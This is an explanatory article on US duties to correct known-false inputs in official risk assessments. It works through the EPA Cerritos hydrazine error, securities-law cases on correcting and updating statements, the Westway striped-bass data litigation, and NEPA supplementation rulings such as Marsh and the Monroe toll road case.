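# Duties to correct known-false inputs in official risk assessments

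## What is a known-false input, and what does correcting it involve?

A risk assessment is an official estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is. Agencies rely on these estimates when deciding whether to license a factory, how clean a polluted site must be, or whether to approve a reactor or an aircraft. Each estimate is based on inputs, which are measurements, parameters, assumptions and test results. A known-false input is one that someone responsible for the assessment knows to be wrong or without factual basis. Environmental statutes, nuclear and aviation rules, professional codes and securities law all contain duties that bear on what should happen when such an input is discovered while a decision still rests on it. Those duties differ in whom they bind and what they require. Much depends on the kind of error, who knows about it, how much it matters, and whether the input was false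 from the start or became false later.

### From inputs to a decision

In the early 1980s, US health, safety and environmental regulators settled on a four-step procedure for assessing risk. Boyd (2024), in *De-Risking Environmental Law*, lists the steps as hazard identification (whether a substance causes harm), dose-response assessment (how much harm a given dose does), exposure assessment (how large a dose people receive) and risk characterization (what risk follows from those answers combined).

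The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) follows a similar chain in its National-Scale Air Toxics Assessment, a periodic survey of the health risks of polluted air. For the edition covering 2002, staff compiled a national inventory of emissions, then estimated the resulting concentrations in outdoor air, how much of that air people breathe, and the risk of cancer and other illness (EPA 2009). An error in the inventory passes through every later step because nobody measures the emissions again.

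Take a plant that reports emitting 10 tonnes of a carcinogenic gas a year, and suppose that the risk to its neighbours is proportional to emissions:

risk = k × emissions

Here k combines the effects of the weather, the distance to the nearest houses, the potency of the gas and the length of exposure. If k is 8 cancers per million people per tonne and the plant's stated emissions are 10 tonnes, the assessment reports a risk of 80 per million. The limit is 100, so the regulator grants a permit. Then a test of the chimney shows that the plant emits 15 tonnes. The risk is now 120 per million, which is over the limit, even though the model was sound and the regulator applied the limit correctly.

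The size of error needed to change the result depends on the margin between the reported risk and the limit. Here the limit is 100 and the reported risk is 80, so the plant is over the limit if it understated the input by a factor of more than 1.25. Had it reported 5 tonnes and a risk of 40, the same 1.5-fold error would have meant a corrected risk of 60, and the permit would not have been affected even though the input was just as false. Real rules often have several limits. In the Los Angeles region, a plant must notify its neighbours at a cancer risk of 10 per million, the level for action to reduce the risk is 25, and the local air regulator classes 100 as a significant risk (Moaveni, 2010, *Annual Report on AB 2588 Air Toxics “Hot Spots” Program*).

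For complex systems such as reactors, engineers often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A false input can leave one of the argument's claims unsupported, which is a different problem from making a risk figure inaccurate. Developers of artificial intelligence have also begun to write safety cases, whose inputs are largely evaluations, or tests of what a model can do or tends to do.

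### Five defects, and two things that resemble them

The simplest defect is an honest error. In 2011 EPA published a cleanup standard for 1,4-dioxane, an industrial solvent. The campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) noticed that the figure had changed and asked why. According to PEER (2012), EPA admitted that it had printed the wrong number, which was more than fifty times higher than the one it had meant to publish. The mistake made the solvent look far safer than EPA believed it to be.

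Some false inputs were once correct but are now outdated. In 1989, a federal report named Shell's refinery in Carson, California, among the country's worst cancer risks because of one chemical. The refinery's manager replied that the plant had stopped using it more than a year earlier (*Refinery Says It Has Quit Using EPA-Cited Chemical*, Los Angeles Times, 1989). That was the company's own claim, but outdated inputs of this kind are fairly common.

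An assertion without basis is a claim about something nobody measured. For example, an engineer may call emissions negligible because the project needs them to be, or because everyone has always assumed they are. The claim may still be true by luck. A well-known dispute of this sort concerned the official account of fish in the Hudson River that supported Westway, a highway planned for Manhattan's shore.

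An inflated value, such as an overstated safety margin or project benefit, is based on a real measurement that someone has raised beyond what the evidence supports. Lowering a measured 15 tonnes of emissions to 10 is the same act in the other direction. A fabricated value, such as a reading entered for a day when the monitor was switched off, has no measurement behind it.

The work of correcting an input depends on how it came to be false. After a misprint, the right number is usually on file. Correcting a baseless assertion may require a study that nobody did, which can take years. If someone fabricated a reading, the reviewer also has to recheck all of that person's other work, because they may have invented other readings.

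A scientifically disputed input differs from a known-false one. Boyd reports that EPA has been reassessing dioxin's cancer risk for more than thirty years, with estimates that vary by three orders of magnitude and no agreed criteria for settling the question. A regulator who adopts one of those estimates may well turn out to be wrong, but nobody responsible for it knows today that it is wrong. Boyd argues more broadly that endless debate over models and technique has kept agencies from protecting the public. If he is right, a loose definition of "known-false" would give opponents of any rule another way to delay it, since they could call every contested parameter an error. An official can just as easily describe a plain falsehood as an uncertainty. One workable test is to ask the people who defend a figure for their evidence. Scientists on each side of the dioxin question can produce studies,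 but someone who still defends the 10 tonnes after a sound chimney test has no evidence to offer.

A conservative input is a value that analysts deliberately choose to be cautious and disclose as cautious. According to Moaveni, when Quemetco, a lead smelter in the City of Industry, California, prepared a risk assessment in 2009, the tests and calculations used the maximum throughput in its permit, 600 tons a day. The smelter may process less on an ordinary day, but readers can see that the figure is a ceiling, so it doesn't mislead them. EPA's national assessment likewise assumed that people breathe the same concentrations for 70 years, and NBC San Diego's *SoCal City Ranks Worst in Nation for Cancer Risk* reported that assumption to the public. Without the disclosure, a decision-maker would mistake the ceiling for a best estimate, and the same number would have the effect of an inflated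 value.

### The Cerritos case

False inputs can also make a place look more dangerous than it is. On 24 June 2009, EPA released its air assessment for 2002, which ranked a neighbourhood of Cerritos, a city of about 53,000 people near Los Angeles, highest in the country for cancer risk. NBC San Diego reported a risk of more than 1,200 per million, 34 times the national average, and opened its story by suggesting that residents might want to rethink where they lived. Moaveni later wrote that one chemical, hydrazine, from one metal-processing plant accounted for over 95 percent of the risk.

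The local air regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (South Coast AQMD), sent inspectors and engineers to the plant, which the company Heraeus ran in neighbouring Santa Fe Springs. Randy Economy (2009), a local blogger, reposted the district's release of 9 July. EPA had listed the plant as emitting 1,250 pounds of hydrazine in 2002. District engineers sampled the exhaust stacks and the air downwind and estimated current emissions at less than two pounds a year. They used this to model a maximum lifetime cancer risk of 0.5 per million, compared with EPA's estimate of 1,244 per million. The plant had not reported emitting 1,250 pounds since about 1991, under a previous owner, and the district was still trying to find out whether it had ever emitted that much. South Coast AQMD also posted the finding of no significant cancer risk on its news page.

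The outdated emissions figure does not explain the whole gap. Reducing the estimate of 1,244 per million in proportion to emissions, from 1,250 pounds to two, gives about 2 per million, which is still four times the district's result. EPA had also put the plant in the wrong location, as Moaveni noted, and the two agencies may have modelled exposure differently. On 17 August, less than eight weeks after the release, EPA announced revised results for the census tracts near Cerritos, using corrected emissions and location data. The same notice still described the 2002 inventory as the most complete and up-to-date available.

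EPA also agreed to show state and local agencies its preliminary findings before future releases. In October 2009 it shared a draft of the next assessment, for 2005, and district staff checked the 57 plants in their area that the draft listed as high-risk. They found that 34 had gone out of business and 11 had changed their processes before 2005 in ways that eliminated the key toxic compounds. Moaveni traced the problem to how EPA merged its data. EPA used a new submission to update an old figure only when both the plant and the pollutant matched, so when a plant closed or stopped using a chemical, the old emissions carried over from year to year. She did not expressly say that this caused the hydrazine figure, though it would produce errors of that kind.

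Overstating a risk can also cause harm, even when it looks like caution. South Coast AQMD's *Annual Report for 2009 on AB 2588 Air Toxics Hot Spots Program* (2010) attributed the city's ranking to "significant errors" in the federal assessment, and the district wanted its staff to be free to audit plants that were actually high-risk. Errors in such inventories do not consistently overstate or understate risk. When EPA recomputed the cancer risks near a set of industrial plants in 1990, it lowered 139 estimates and raised 42, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. For a Unocal plant in La Mirada, the estimate fell from possibly more than 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

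### Correcting and updating

The hydrazine figure was old, but it is a separate question whether it was false or merely out of date. US courts have addressed that distinction in securities law, where shareholders sue companies over misleading statements. A duty to correct applies to a statement that was false when made, while a duty to update applies to one that was true when made but that later events have made out of date. The lawyer Robert Rosenblum separated the two duties in a 1991 article, and the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit took up the distinction on 4 April 1995.

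In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine Company Inc*, a shareholder, Alan Stransky, alleged that warranty costs were climbing in early 1989 on diesel engines that Cummins had redesigned to meet new EPA emissions standards, while the company told the press that the engines "were coming down on their cost curves". Writing for the court, Kanne (1995) stated that a company must correct, within a reasonable time, a historical statement that it believed to be true and that later information shows was not. He declined to recognise a duty to update forecasts. Under Rule 10b-5, the federal rule against securities fraud, courts judge a statement by the circumstances in which the speaker made it, not by later events. A forecast can create liability under the rule only if the company made it in bad faith or without a reasonable basis. The court sent part of the case back for further proceedings and did not decide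 whether Cummins had misstated anything. The case is weaker authority for the duty to correct than its plain language suggests, because Cummins had not disputed that such a duty exists, and Kanne noted that the Supreme Court had addressed neither duty.

Six years later the same court applied the distinction to Abbott Laboratories, which had filed its annual report on 9 March 1999 and received a threatening letter from the Food and Drug Administration dated 17 March. Shareholders argued that Abbott then had to correct the report. Easterbrook (2001), in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories*, answered that nothing in the report had been incorrect on 9 March. In his example, a company that reports last year's income as $500 million when it was $400 million must fix the error, but a company that projects $125 million for the coming quarter and earns $100 million has nothing to correct. Easterbrook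 wanted a "sharp line" because US law has companies report at set intervals, and a general duty to update would replace that system with continuous disclosure without Congress voting for the change.

Other lawyers distinguish less sharply between the duty to correct and the duty to update. The law firm Day Pitney has advised that a duty to update may arise while a material forecast remains "alive in the marketplace". Mendelsohn and Brush (2015) found that courts were generally more receptive to the duty to correct, except where the original statement was vague or the contrary information was unreliable.

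The same distinction applies to the plant. "The plant emitted 10 tonnes last year" is a historical statement, and if the true figure was 15, it needs correcting. "The plant will emit 10 tonnes a year" may have been a fair forecast until the owner added a second production line, and then only a duty to update would cover it. Whether a number needs correcting therefore depends largely on the date the assessment attaches to it. The figure of 1,250 pounds of hydrazine may have been accurate for 1991, but EPA used it for 2002, and for that year it was almost certainly already false when EPA published it. EPA had been more open about old data in its assessment for 1996. Water & Wastes Digest's *EPA Releases Risk Estimates for 33 Toxic Air Pollutants* reported that those figures came with a warning that they did not reflect later cuts in pollution.

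Securities law is an imperfect guide to government assessments because it is meant to protect people who buy and sell shares. It generally doesn't require companies to update earlier statements, which makes sense when they publish new accounts every quarter. A permit can depend on a single assessment for years, which is a reason to expect more updating from agencies than from companies.

### What "known" can mean

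Through most of 2011, EPA had not noticed the 1,4-dioxane error, although comparing the published figure with the intended one would have revealed it. For the period before October, a critic could claim at most that EPA should have known, meaning that a competent person doing the job properly would have found the error. PEER's request for records in late October gave the agency reason to investigate, and in late December an official conceded by telephone that the change was a mistake. By then EPA had actual knowledge, because a person there held the right information and understood that it contradicted the published figure. Recklessness falls between actual knowledge and "should have known", and Kanne's opinion treats it as a possible basis for fraud liability where a company did not know that its statement was false.

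Knowledge inside an organisation is harder to attribute. Stransky alleged that technical staff at Cummins had drawn graphs of the rising warranty costs, and that the directors had discussed the problem at a board meeting in February 1989, before the press releases of April. On that account, the directors themselves knew. If the graphs had never left the engineering department, or if an outside testing firm had drawn them, the input would still be known-false as long as the engineer or contractor was among those responsible for the assessment. Whether the law treats the agency or company itself as knowing is a separate question, and the answer can depend on the legal rule. A rule that counts only what the head of an agency knew gives that person a reason not to ask. Counting everything that any contractor knew, however, can put an agency in breach over a fact that nobody passed on. A "should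 have known" standard goes further than either and in effect creates a duty to check.

### What "material" means

A material error is one large enough that it could change the conclusion or the decision. Securities law uses a slightly different test. Kanne quoted the Supreme Court's version, under which an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would think it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available". The fact need not have changed the investor's decision. An error that moved the plant's risk from 80 to 98 per million would meet this test. The plant would still be under the limit, but a regulator who thought she had a margin of 20 would want to know it was only 2.

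Small errors also combine. Suppose emissions are 1.2 times the stated figure and the gas is 1.2 times as potent as the assessment assumed. With either error alone, the true risk would be 96 per million, which is within the limit, but with both it is 115. An official who tests each error separately and dismisses each as immaterial will leave the plant over the limit and record neither error.

Whether an error is material also depends on how the assessment is used. EPA ruled out using the results of its *1996 Modeled Exposure Concentrations for Hydrazine* to set regulatory requirements, but expected them to inform its priorities. An error in such an assessment can send inspectors to the wrong town even if it never alters a permit.

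### The separate acts of correction

Someone who learns that an input is false may have to stop relying on it, tell the decision-maker, tell the public, recompute the result, and reconsider the decision. A law or professional code can require only some of these acts, and they often happen at different times.

EPA's Mid-Atlantic office wrote to state agencies about the 1,4-dioxane figure on 10 January 2012, but EPA did not plan to publish the corrected number until March. Writing to the states first makes sense, since a state can stop using a wrong number before the right one is available. The delay before the letter is harder to defend. By PEER's account, the letter was the first official confirmation, so a campaign group had EPA's admission at least ten days before the agencies responsible for cleanups heard officially.

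An agency can publish a correction by replacing the number without comment or by showing what changed. A page of EPA's *Assessing Outdoor Air Near Schools* shows original and revised readings for one elementary school side by side in a table, so a parent could see which readings had been too low. The 1,3-butadiene reading for one day in September 2009 was revised from 0.064 to 0.097 micrograms per cubic metre, and the carbon tetrachloride reading for another day from 1.013 to 0.774.

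Recomputing risk is trivial when it is proportional to emissions, and slower when the plant's location is also wrong. Reconsidering the decision is the most demanding step, and an agency's motives for doing so can be hard to determine. In October 2009, EPA proposed to withdraw parts of a January 2009 rule that had left the 1995 air standards for oil refineries in place (Society of Environmental Journalists, 2009). Environmental groups had argued that the underlying assessment drastically underestimated the refineries' emissions. But a new administration had also taken office between the rule and the proposal, and the proposal alone does not show which of the two led the agency to act.

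A regulator who reconsiders a decision may still leave it in place. With the risk at 120 per million, she might revoke the plant's permit or require a filter that brings emissions back under 12.5 tonnes. If the corrected risk had been 60 per million, she could have left the permit alone and recorded the correct number. An analyst can stop using the 10-tonne figure and report the 15 tonnes on the day the chimney test comes in, but only someone with authority over the permit can reopen it.

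## What did officials do when the Westway fish data proved false?

Westway was a plan to replace Manhattan's crumbling West Side Highway with a road that would run mostly through a tunnel in new landfill along the Hudson River. New York State would build it, and the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) would pay 90 percent of the cost. The landfill would cover the water between the old piers, known as the interpier area, and needed a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, which controls construction in navigable rivers. In January 1977, FHWA and the state transportation department told the public that almost no fish lived in the interpier area. By the spring of 1980, the state's contractor had found that large numbers of young striped bass spent the winter there.

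The public record of how officials responded comes mainly from two 1982 trials before Thomas Griesa, a federal district judge in Manhattan. He ruled on the Corps's permit on 31 March, in *Action for Rational Transit v. West Side Highway Project* (1982), and on FHWA's conduct on 30 June, in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1982). An appeals court later upheld most of his rulings but thought he had judged the two federal agencies too harshly, so his findings about motive are more reliable for some of the people involved than for others.

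### The "biological wasteland"

FHWA and the state made the claim in an environmental impact statement (EIS), a detailed public statement US law requires before major federal actions that significantly affect the environment. The consulting firm Sydec drafted the EIS and led the West Side Highway Project ("the Project"), a unit of the state transportation department that consisted almost entirely of outside consultants. Sydec's head, Lowell Bridwell, was the Project's executive director.

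The fish data came from another consultant's minnow-trap survey in May and June 1973. The survey gave a number for only one catch, six tomcod across eight stations. The technical report behind the EIS called the area a "biological wasteland", even though it also reported unexpected finds of snails, crabs and worms, and sightings of fish at the surface and in midwater. In the EIS, Sydec described the basins between the piers as "biologically impoverished" and concluded that filling them would have little effect on the estuary's productivity.

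The National Marine Fisheries Service had objected in 1974 that a draft lacked the information needed for a valid assessment. Kearse (1983), writing for the appeals court in *Sierra Club v. United States Army Corps of Engineers*, noted that the Project did no new sampling in response. FHWA officials testified that they had either been unaware of the comment or thought it unimportant compared with Westway's other issues.

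Bridwell, his employee Joan Walter and the FHWA ecologist Fred Bank all admitted at trial that they had realised the 1973 sampling was inadequate before they saw any newer results. The consultants had sampled at an unrepresentative time of year and used faulty techniques, so they found almost no fish. These admissions don't show that anyone knew in 1977 that the fish were there, and Griesa said explicitly that no substantial evidence then pointed to a fish habitat. The fault in the 1977 environmental impact statement was its categorical claim, made without any basis, that the area was not a fish habitat.

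### What the new study found

The state applied for the landfill permit in April 1977. EPA, the Fisheries Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service all objected. The Project replied with several hundred pages, calling EPA's position "fundamentally biased and prejudged". Late in 1978, EPA persuaded the state to commission a new study, which the state's transportation commissioner approved over Bridwell's objection. The engineering firm Lawler, Matusky & Skelly ("Lawler") began sampling in April 1979. In May, the Corps's district engineer decided to recommend the permit anyway, and in his formal report that September he said he did not need the results.

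Lawler towed large nets at eight stations every month for 13 months and converted each catch into the number of fish per ten-minute tow. Two of the stations were between the piers, one off Canal Street and one off 34th Street. Griesa reproduced the striped bass catches from these two stations for the colder months. He corrected an apparent misprint in the March figure for Canal Street.

| Date | Canal Street | 34th Street | In the progress report of June 1980? |
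|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 1979 | 22.5 | 66.7 | Yes |
| 1 November | 10 | 105 | Yes |
| 20 November | 120 | 210 | Yes |
| 19 December | 130 | 280 | No |
| 24 January 1980 | 610 | 45 | No |
| 20 February | 147.5 | 55 | No |
| 18 March | 100 | 10 | No |
| 21 April | 120 | 180 | No |

From October to March, striped bass were 15 to 105 times as numerous between the piers as at the other river stations. More than 90 percent of those between the piers were in their first or second winter. Lawler then added 20 stations, from the Lower Bay to Haverstraw Bay, to see whether the young fish also wintered elsewhere. In February 1980, it sampled 26 stations outside the interpier area. The largest catch, on the New Jersey shore directly opposite, was about a third of the interpier catch. Catches at four other stations were between a seventh and a quarter of the interpier catch, and the remaining 21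 stations had few striped bass or none.

The finding mattered beyond Manhattan because the Hudson supplied an estimated 18 to 32 percent of the striped bass in the New York Bight and Long Island Sound.

### How the Project kept the results from the Corps

Lawler reported its results regularly to Walter and Bridwell. Walter passed some on to FHWA and to Linda Monte, a junior biologist at the Corps. In late 1979 and early 1980, the Corps's division office, which was reviewing the district engineer's recommendation, asked the Project for the sampling data. Bridwell refused, saying the Corps might have to release them under the Freedom of Information Act. He promised a report in June instead.

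In June the Corps received a "progress report" with data only up to November 1979, although Lawler had finished sampling in April. The report left out the five samplings from December onwards, in which the average catch at the two interpier stations was nearly twice that of the three autumn samplings. It also left out the comparison with the added stations, which had begun in January. Even so, EPA wrote to FHWA on 28 August that the progress report contradicted the EIS.

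By then the Project had the full results. A draft of Lawler's final report had arrived around 7 August, and the Project gave copies to the state and FHWA. But nobody brought the draft when the Project and FHWA met the Corps on 13 August. They talked mainly about mitigation, or ways to make up for the lost habitat, such as building underwater jetties or leaving parts of the old piers in place.

On 20 August the Project and Lawler met FHWA without the Corps, and two FHWA employees, Bank and Charles O'Donnell, wrote memoranda of the meeting. Bank recorded that the fill would remove roughly half of the available habitat, and that the loss could be significant, both in "direct population losses" and in harm to future stocks. O'Donnell wrote that the Corps expected its support for the permit to be "more defensible" if mitigation plans came with it. Bridwell and Walter later disputed parts of both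 memoranda. Griesa believed the memoranda, reasoning that errors were unlikely to fall so selectively on the points that damaged the defence.

Lawler issued the first volume of its final report on 8 September. The firm disclosed that it had found 22 species between the piers, but obscured how the site compared with others. One bar graph averaged the striped bass catches in a way that cut the interpier numbers to about a third of their true size. If the February figures were cut that much, the site would look no richer than the New Jersey shore. Lawler described in the text how winter flounder, which were more abundant outside the interpier area, varied between sites, but did not do so for striped bass. It concluded that the area appeared to be "one of many available habitats".

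The Corps, EPA and the two wildlife agencies received the report at a meeting that day. When staff from the wildlife agencies tried to discuss the significant effect on fish habitat, Lawler's representative asked what effect they meant. He and the Project then denied that there was a significant effect, though they had described it to FHWA 19 days earlier. A Corps representative told the agencies to treat the highway's location as fixed and comment only on mitigation.

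### The letter of 9 October

Lawyers for the Sierra Club, an environmental group, had written to the Corps on 12 August asking for a new EIS. The Corps passed the question to FHWA, which passed it to the Project. On 9 October, FHWA wrote to the Corps that no new EIS was necessary, because the recent data did "not change the basic conclusion, that is, fish use the area". The 1977 conclusion had been that the area had almost no fish. Griesa called the letter's account of fisheries "simply fraudulent".

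Graham Bailey, the FHWA engineer responsible for Westway, testified four times in one day that the state or its consultants had drafted the passage. The next day he said he had written it himself. FHWA's lawyer then produced a letter showing that the state had sent Bailey the wording. After the trial, Walter found a memorandum of 3 September in which the law firm Beveridge & Diamond had used much of the same language and advised that no new statement was required. Griesa concluded that Walter had taken part in the drafting, and that both she and Bridwell knew the letter was false.

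The decision was just as hard to trace. Victor Taylor, who signed the letter and was responsible for the decision at FHWA, said he had relied on Bailey, who said he had relied on the agency's biologists. Bank, the ecologist Bailey presumably meant, testified that the new data raised the kind of issue an EIS should explore, but that nobody had asked him whether to issue one. Bridwell said he had called a new statement the "safer course of action" but had not recommended it.

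The Corps accepted FHWA's advice on 26 November. Its division office suggested filing the Lawler report with EPA as supplemental information, but nobody followed up. Robert Pierce, the division's senior biologist, had warned his superiors that losing the area might reduce the number of fish the estuary could support, but they didn't ask him for a full analysis. The Corps issued the permit on 13 March 1981, and Pierce later analysed the data on his own initiative. He found that catches of young striped bass at the interpier and New Jersey sites were about 15 times the average for the exploratory stations.

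### The officials' defence

FHWA and the Project maintained that they had received the Lawler results as a routine matter and had acted in good faith. Bailey called the conflict with the EIS a "data discrepancy" with no environmental consequence because "the fish had elsewhere to go". On this view, the EIS had described the site wrongly, but its conclusion still held because the landfill would have little effect on the estuary as a whole. The Corps argued that nobody had proved the habitat was "critical", meaning that its loss would cause a major decline in the Hudson's striped bass.

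Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that young striped bass wintered in the area, but they disagreed about whether the area was critical. Carter Braxton Dew, who ran the Lawler study and wrote the text of its report, thought the fish had plenty of other places to go, though he called this tentative and wanted a longer study. The Fisheries Service had warned that the landfill could jeopardise the whole Hudson population, but in the end it did not take its objection to the Army's civilian leadership, saying that it lacked a "firm conviction" that the damage would be severe and irreversible.

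Griesa answered that the duty to disclose did not depend on whether the habitat was critical. The landfill would destroy a productive habitat, which was enough to require disclosure, particularly when the public had been told the opposite. He also rejected the claim of good faith, because officials who thought the results insignificant would have had little reason to describe serious losses in private and deny them in public. Kearse agreed that the Project's efforts to avoid disclosure suggested that it considered the data highly significant.

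By the end of the second trial, the state and federal lawyers had virtually conceded that Lawler's report left out relevant information. They argued that this had deceived no one, because specialists at the agencies could piece the facts together. Griesa accepted that the specialists could do this to some extent, but officials had still used the report's conclusions to justify their decisions, and the defendants had repeatedly cited those conclusions in court.

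### What the courts ordered

In March 1982, Griesa set aside the landfill permit because the Corps had neither disclosed the facts about fish nor properly considered them. In June, he found that the people who wrote the EIS "knew, or should have known" that their claims about fish were baseless. He held that FHWA had a duty to issue a supplemental statement, which corrects or adds to an earlier EIS, and had "wilfully refused" to do so.

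Griesa gave two grounds for that duty. First, the EIS had not been true or adequate on fisheries, so FHWA had to correct it. Second, even if the EIS had been justified on the information available in 1977, the Lawler data were important enough to require a supplement. These grounds parallel the duty to correct and the duty to update in securities law, although here both led to the same remedy. Griesa rejected the Sierra Club's claims that new information about costs, traffic, air pollution and alternative routes also required a supplement.

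The judge barred FHWA from approving or funding Westway until it had complied. He also ordered the agencies to keep records of all their deliberations and appointed a special master, an outside officer who could question officials and review their drafts. He blocked federal reimbursement of the roughly $97 million that the state had agreed to pay the city for the site, but the appeals court reversed that order in a separate decision.

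In February 1983, Kearse upheld the findings that both agencies had violated the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires impact statements, and that the Corps had also violated the Clean Water Act. She left in place the ban on landfill and the order for a new statement on fisheries. She also upheld the record-keeping order, which she considered unusual but justified because the agencies had lost records, witnesses had forgotten important events, and none of the Corps's decision-makers had testified.

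She struck out the requirement to update the EIS on other subjects. Griesa had found no violation on those subjects, and she held that the agencies should judge whether new information was significant enough for a supplement. She also removed the special master, since neither agency had a history of defying court orders and she expected the injunctions and the record-keeping to be enough.

Kearse also narrowed the findings of bad faith. She agreed that the evidence amply supported them against the Project, but she was inclined to accept them against FHWA only from 20 August 1980, when the agency learned what the data meant. She doubted that the Corps had acted in bad faith at all, and noted that Griesa himself had praised every witness's candour at the end of the first trial. She attributed most of the agencies' early failures to a willingness to "sit back and allow others to do work entrusted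 to them".

The ruling left the agencies free to build Westway. Kearse wrote that FHWA could lawfully have decided that the highway was worth the harm to fish, but that it had never made that judgment. She would not have ordered a new statement if the existing one had used reasonable data, analysed them properly and simply reached the wrong conclusion.

### The second round

The agencies reconsidered Westway, which led to another trial. The Corps's district engineer planned a 17-month study covering two winters, but his superiors allowed only four months. In a draft supplement in May 1984, the Corps found that the landfill would have a significant adverse impact on striped bass, a finding that would have obliged it to refuse the permit under Clean Water Act rules. In the final version that November, it described the impact as minor. It issued the permit in February 1985.

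The Corps claimed it had meant "minor" all along. After 30 days of trial, Griesa (1985), in *Sierra Club v. US Army Corps of Engineers*, did not find this credible and held that the new conclusion was arbitrary. The Corps had relied heavily on a theory, attributed to the consultant William Dovel, that striped bass only sheltered between the piers while migrating. Dovel had drafted a report that substantially undercut the theory. The Corps knew the report existed but never obtained it.

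The record-keeping order had not worked either. The district engineer, Fletcher Griffis, had told his staff in writing to record contacts "of any and all manner", but they kept no record of what people said at many important meetings and sometimes destroyed their notes and calculations. Kearse seems to have been too optimistic in expecting the order to help keep the agencies within the law without a special master.

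The new statement also misstated the project's purpose. The agencies presented Westway to the public as mainly a replacement highway, at a cost of about $2 billion. Griffis then approved it as a "redevelopment" project and testified that $50 million of improvements to the existing road would meet the transport need. He admitted that he could not have granted the permit if he had classed Westway as a highway.

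On 7 August 1985, Griesa announced a permanent injunction against the permit, the federal funding and the construction. The appeals court ruled on 11 September. According to *Sierra Club v. Corps of Eng'rs* (1985), a summary in the Environmental Law Reporter, the court agreed that the supplement was inadequate and the permit arbitrary, but also found that the district court had abused its discretion in conducting the case. New York gave up on Westway later that month.

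## When must a US agency correct an environmental assessment?

The judges who stopped the Westway highway project applied the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The Act has no general clause on correcting an environmental impact statement (EIS) after publication, but courts have inferred a duty to correct from the Act's purpose. They have enforced it against agencies that published materially false statements, dismissed contrary expert evidence without a reasoned answer, or ignored significant new information while they still had decisions to make. The duty is procedural, so an agency that corrects its EIS may then approve the same project. It applies to the agency, and individual officials' duties come from other rules.

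### When new information requires a supplement

The leading case concerned a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon, which the Army Corps of Engineers had about one-third built. In a 1980 supplement to its EIS, the Corps had predicted that the dam would have no major effect on fish production, though cloudy water might sometimes spoil the fishing. Opponents asked the courts to order a second supplement, citing two documents. In a 1985 memorandum, two state biologists used a draft study of a neighbouring dam to argue that the new one would harm fishing downstream. The second document was a set of soil maps, which the opponents took as a sign of cloudier water.

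Justice Stevens, writing for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court, set out the test in *Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989). An agency must supplement its environmental impact statement if major federal action remains to occur and new information shows that this action will affect the environment significantly, in a way or to an extent that the agency has not already considered. Stevens reasoned that the National Environmental Policy Act exists to stop agencies from acting on incomplete information and regretting it when it is too late to correct the decision, and that this purpose still applies after a project receives its first approval. But he also held that agencies need not write a supplement every time new information appears, because they would then never reach a final decision.

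The Corps won. It had written a formal report on the two documents and hired two independent experts, who found significant fault with the state study. Stevens wrote that when specialists disagree, an agency may rely on the reasonable opinions of its own qualified experts, even if a judge finds the other side more persuasive. Courts can overturn a refusal to supplement only if it was "arbitrary or capricious", but they must still read the record to confirm that the agency evaluated the new information and didn't just want to close the matter.

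Many appeals courts now ask whether new information presents a "seriously different picture" of a project's effects. In *Acting with No Regret* (2014), Smith and Kanatas reviewed 25 years of rulings under *Marsh*. Courts tended to dismiss information that resembled what the agency had already studied, was speculative, conflicted with common sense, left the important assumptions in the environmental impact statement intact, or would be studied separately. The agency's response often decided the case. Agencies did better when they documented their review, used established experts and answered the point directly. Smith and Kanatas represented Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff in licensing disputes, and part of their article advises agencies on reducing legal risk. Still, their list suggests that a known-false input is among the harder things for an agency to dismiss if an important conclusion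 depends on it.

*Marsh* does not distinguish between correcting an assessment and updating it. The duty to supplement depends on whether the agency still has an action to take. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this point in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). The Bureau of Land Management had adopted a plan for desert land in Utah, and environmental groups argued that an unprecedented increase in off-road driving required a supplement. The Court held that approving the plan was the federal action, so once the Bureau had approved it, no action remained that could require a supplement.

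Legal Planet's *The problem of stale NEPA reviews* (2013), by a law blogger who had played a very small part in the case on the environmental groups' side, described *Norton* as a significant cut in the duty to supplement. While the case was pending, the lawyers Yost and Widman had argued that many federal actions are ongoing rather than single events, and that circumstances can change greatly while an agency carries out a plan. The court's rule for land-use plans leaves a large gap. If an agency learns the day after its last decision on a project that someone fabricated the fish counts in its EIS, and it has nothing left to approve, fund or build, it has no duty to supplement under *Norton*. At Westway, by contrast, the permit and most of the federal money were still to come when the fish data arrived.

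### The Monroe toll road

In 2007, North Carolina's transportation department proposed a twenty-mile toll road, the Monroe Connector Bypass, between Union County and the county that contains Charlotte. It prepared the EIS under the supervision of FHWA, which had also overseen Westway. To measure the road's effects, the two agencies compared a future with the road to a "no build" baseline without it. They took the baseline from a local planning body, whose model distributed expected growth among 571 zones according to seven factors, including travel time to work. The planners had calculated travel times from the region's future road network, which included the toll road.

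Shorter commutes attract new houses and businesses, and that development can do substantial environmental damage. If the baseline already includes the shorter commutes a road would bring, the comparison will show the road causing little extra growth and make it look less harmful than it is.

Conservation groups noticed that the agencies had forecast less traffic in 2035 with the road than without it, and asked whether the no-build forecast assumed the road would exist. The agencies issued a lower no-build forecast, said they had "inadvertently overestimated" the first one, and told the public that their other conclusions remained valid. When the US Fish and Wildlife Service raised the same question, the agencies' consultant, Baker Engineering, replied that the projections did not account for the road. The Service asked whether they were "doubly sure". Baker then asked local officials whether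 they agreed with its assumption, and passed on their answers, which generally confirmed it. The Service remained concerned about the road's impact, but gave the agencies the approval they needed under the Endangered Species Act. In August 2010, the agencies made their final decision to build the road, at a cost of about $800 million, and again denied that the projections accounted for it.

They admitted the truth only after the conservation groups sued. On appeal, they conceded that they had learned of the problem during the environmental review, even though they publicly denied it throughout that review. The baseline was therefore a known-false input under even the strictest standard of knowledge.

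In the Fourth Circuit case *North Carolina Wildlife Federation v. North Carolina Department of Transportation* (2012), the agencies argued that admitting the error in court had cured it. Judge Motz replied that courts judge a decision on the record the agency had when it made the decision. The public had never had a chance to comment on what the baseline actually contained. The agencies also called the error unimportant because travel time was only one of several factors. But travel time had disproportionate weight in the model, and the agencies themselves had repeatedly said that shorter journeys spur development.

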